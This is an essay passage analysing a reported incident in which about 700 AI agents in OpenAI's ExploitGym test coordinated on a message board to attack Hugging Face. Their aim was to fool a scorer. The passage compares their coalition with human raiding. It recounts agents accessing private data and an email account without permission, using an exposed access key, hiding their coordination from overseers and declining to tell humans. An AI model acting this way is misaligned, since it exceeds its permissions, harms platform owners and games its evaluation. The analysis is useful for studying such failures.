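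OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

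On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages and asked for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing there. By July 13, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents soon worked out what their flags must be. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the flags in the intended way. They started several large projects to fool this scorer. Some hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. At first, some agents asked for access to private datasets, and a few requests succeeded. On July 11, after an agent found a way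 to access data without permission, hundreds of others joined the attack, bringing the total to about 700.

They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed with what they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

METR had AI analysts look for the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

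| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The analysts were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so they may have made the motives look more reasonable than they were.

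Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. They hoped to find something interesting and share it.

### Recruiting and organizing

Leadership of the wider effort passed to an agent with the same impossible task as the one that had first asked for help, but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The older agent sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The new organizer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this organizer.

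It also appointed recruiters to find agents to run experiments that could help everyone but would probably make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen their flag and so thought the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another told it that the result would save hundreds and asked it to keep its word. The first agent appears to have given in, reasoning that the benefit to the others outweighed what it stood to lose.

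Different agents organized the attack on Hugging Face itself. They divided the work into what they called lanes, and a few coordinators assigned agents to them. One coordinator, JAN183411, had made an important breakthrough. When it asked the others to hold off, some decided to wait for its permission to continue.

The agents developed rules that let an agent call a hold on an activity, veto a proposal, or claim ownership of a shared file. These rules often worked, but not always. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Other agents complained that someone had changed their files or ignored their requests to pause.

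The agents also had trouble telling who was who, since anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. Agents on an open message board have to build some substitute for the face recognition available to Tooby and Cosmides's raiders.

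### Who objected

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest of the attack.

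Dissent sometimes changed what the group did. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, but first asked the other agents for consent. One vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking people into granting access), and the email was dropped. The agent that objected had limits, but they were odd, since its own discovery had set off the attack on the day the others joined.

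METR searched all its records for agents that thought of telling a human what was going on. It found between three and six, none of which did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. One agent explained why it went on with the attack: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The second of the two reasons in that sentence is the conformity that Chen found in agents dividing points. The timing of the attack also fits conformity, since participation rose rapidly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after the first success. But other agents could also learn from a success that an attack might be useful, so they could have joined in such numbers without copying anyone. An agent can also misuse Hugging Face without being part of a group. In May, according to OpenAI, an agent that needed a missing file searched for it there with a user's access key that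 it had found exposed online.

### Comparison with human raiding

The attack was a case of coalitional aggression, but it was more like a burglary than a raid.

| Feature | Human raiding | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Attackers prefer to outnumber their victims | About 700 agents, who needed numbers to search and not to overpower anyone |
| Free riders | A constant problem | METR noticed none |
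| Punishment of shirkers | Beatings, fines or a smaller share | Persuasion and pressure, but no punishment in METR's account |
| Enemy image | Often hatred or a wish for revenge | No such motive in METR's list |
| Status | Rank, and in some societies more wives | Influence for skilled or long-running agents, with no evidence that they wanted rank for itself |
| Division of gains | Attackers expect a share of the spoils | Agents posted most discoveries for everyone |

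Much of the difference comes from what the attackers were trying to gain. When a Turkana raider takes a cow, there is one fewer for his companions, but when an agent learns how a scorer works, every other agent can use the same knowledge. One way the risk contract can fail is that someone is cheated of a fair share, and that could not happen among the agents because they had nothing to divide.

An agent could still have read the board and left the work to others. METR didn't notice any agents doing this, though a small fraction stayed focused on their own tasks, and agents in general preferred work that would help them too. An agent whose own task was impossible gave up little by contributing, because it had little else to do. METR's figures also cover only agents that found the message board. Tens of thousands of agents ran in the test, and those that ended up on the board disproportionately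 had hard tasks and large budgets.

The risk contract works only if nobody knows beforehand who will die. The most striking difference here is that some agents risked failing their own tasks after recruiters chose them in particular for experiments that would probably make them fail.

An agent might accept if it gives even a little weight to other agents' success. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of passing its own task, and giving this up would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would lose 0.05 expected passes and the others would gain 3, so it should accept if it values another agent's pass at more than a sixtieth of its own. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse. Some agents agreed and described what they were doing as altruistic, so they seem to have given the others' success some weight. In this respect, they are closer to Choi and Bowles's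 altruists than to men who join a raid for cattle.

Parochial altruism also requires hostility to outsiders, and we have no evidence that the agents were hostile. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. When Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, one of the remaining agents treated the failure as an overload and waited. Another reported to the group that its login no longer worked. A human raiding party that met resistance might have wanted revenge, but these agents showed little sign of recognizing that they had an opponent. However, most of the others had stopped running the day before, so we don't know how the whole group would have reacted.

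Indifference was enough to cause the attack. The agents treated Hugging Face as a possible source of useful information. Like Russell's coffee robot, they rarely let the interests of the people who ran the platform change what they did.

There is some evidence of prestige among the agents. They praised useful discoveries, and one called the discovery that made the attack possible "BRILLIANT". They deferred to JAN183411 after its breakthrough, as people defer to a skilled hunter. When the new organizer asked for notes, it promised to credit its predecessor. But a reputation for good work could help an agent get cooperation whether or not it enjoyed being admired, and METR didn't find a desire for rank among the agents' reasons for joining the attack.

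No agent in METR's account was beaten, fined or shut out for holding back, and the coalition still kept going for several days. That agrees with Chen's finding that agents didn't punish members who left. But this wasn't a hard test of whether a coalition can last without punishment, because few agents seem to have wanted to leave, and for most of them the attack carried much less risk than a raid does for a Turkana warrior.

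### Where the cooperation came from

The agents acted together without an evolved coalitional psychology, but they had learned to cooperate in training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents that lacked the tool found their own ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this behavior. The rate of serious unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model.

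This was selection pressure for cooperation, but not for fighting. OpenAI's account gives no sign that training scored teams by their lead over a rival, which would be expected to reward hostility. However, agents were rewarded for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone. Agents that help one another and ignore boundaries can attack an outsider as a group without any separate inclination to attack.

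The agents may also have inherited part of their cooperation from human text. They called themselves a collective and a swarm, and spoke of sacrifice, fairness and "permadeath", a computer-game term for a death that can't be undone. Near-identical copies of a model might have cooperated without these words, or the words might have made them more willing to give up their own tasks. It isn't possible to tell which from the records, and METR couldn't experiment on the internal model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack.

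OpenAI later measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own product. If it holds up, the agents' disregard for boundaries depended heavily on their circumstances, as one would expect of a readiness but not of a persistent motive. METR's inquiry didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful if their tasks had seemed to require it.
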